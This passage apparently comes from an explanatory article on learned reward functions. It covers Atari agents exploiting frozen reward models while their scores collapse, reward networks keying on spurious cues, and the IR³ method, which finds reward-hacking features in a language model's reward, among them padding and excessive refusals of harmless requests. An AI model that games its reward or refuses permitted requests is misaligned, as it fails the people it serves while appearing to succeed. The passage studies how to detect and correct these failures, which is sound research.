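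In Pong and Breakout, the human labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball for an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labelers penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Labeling errors also contributed to the poor result there. Human guidance often created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated some fruitless behavior, although they had expected it to help with exploration. Human choices beat simulated ones only in Beamrider, probably because the implicit shaping happened to help in that game.

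Jenner and Gleave's search could not turn a reward for hitting the ball into a reward for scoring, because the two favor different behavior. Ibarz and colleagues could identify the problem because they had the game's score as a base reward. They plotted the learned reward against the score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, and the two did not match in these three games.

They also took reward models from successful runs and used them, without further updates, to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the reward models, and their predicted reward rose while their scores collapsed. During the original training, people could correct such behavior as it appeared. A learned reward that supports good play while people keep correcting it can therefore still be a poor statement of the objective on its own.

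### Inspecting a learned reward

Other tools test what a learned reward responds to. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and checked their guesses with altered images. They trained one network to reward an agent for covering a goal square. The maps suggested that the network was ignoring where the goal had been, so the researchers erased the goal from the image. The network gave a reward of about 1, as if the agent had reached the goal, because it had learned to give the reward whenever no goal was visible.

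Agents trained on this reward still performed almost as well as agents trained on the true one, because in that environment the goal disappeared from view only when the agent covered it. Agents trained on this reward would fail if another object could remove the goal. In the game Seaquest, another reward network responded mostly to the score display.

Michaud and colleagues found that these tools also highlight changes in reward that don't affect behavior, such as those that potential-based shaping can introduce. Jenner and Gleave therefore recommend simplifying a reward before using the tools on it. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) instead compares what an agent did with an alternative and shows the reward for each. It notes that another option is to learn the reward in a readable form from the start, such as a decision tree, but that this can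 reduce performance.

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents Jenner and Gleave's search as a way to evaluate learned rewards. Bahrpeyma's list of promising problems for future work includes automatic checks for potential-based structure, correct potentials at the end of an episode, and loops that yield a net gain in reward. Such checks would be especially useful for rewards written by language models, which can produce far more rewards than anyone could inspect by hand.

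### Reconstructing a language model's reward

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the reward a language model was trained on from the model's responses. For each prompt, the method takes one response from the trained model and several from the version before training. It then trains a separate network to score the trained model's response highest, and uses the network's score as the reconstructed reward.

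This problem is easier than recovering a reward from an agent's moves because the method treats a whole response as one action. Under its assumptions, each response's score is determined up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained the language model Llama-2-7B on five known reward models. The reconstructed and known rewards gave the higher score to the same response in a pair 84% to 88% of the time. Models retrained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original models, where 50% would mean a judge could not tell them apart.

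The researchers then split each reconstructed reward into a sum of *features*, patterns in the scoring network's internal activity. To find features linked to reward hacking, they collected responses that had scored highly for bad reasons and looked for features that had contributed unusually large amounts to those scores. They found 22 in a reward that overvalued long answers, including features for padding, repetition and unnecessary caveats. They found 19 in a reward that encouraged excessive caution, including features for stock refusals and hedging. Penalizing those 19 features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23% to 8%.

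This goes further than simplifying a reward, because it can remove parts that change the best policy. But the responses alone are not enough to tell which features are unwanted. Rewarding caveats, for example, might be a flaw in a cooking assistant but part of the objective in a medical one. Beigi and colleagues had to supply roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of each kind of hacking, and they acknowledge that this limits the method to problems someone already knows to look for.
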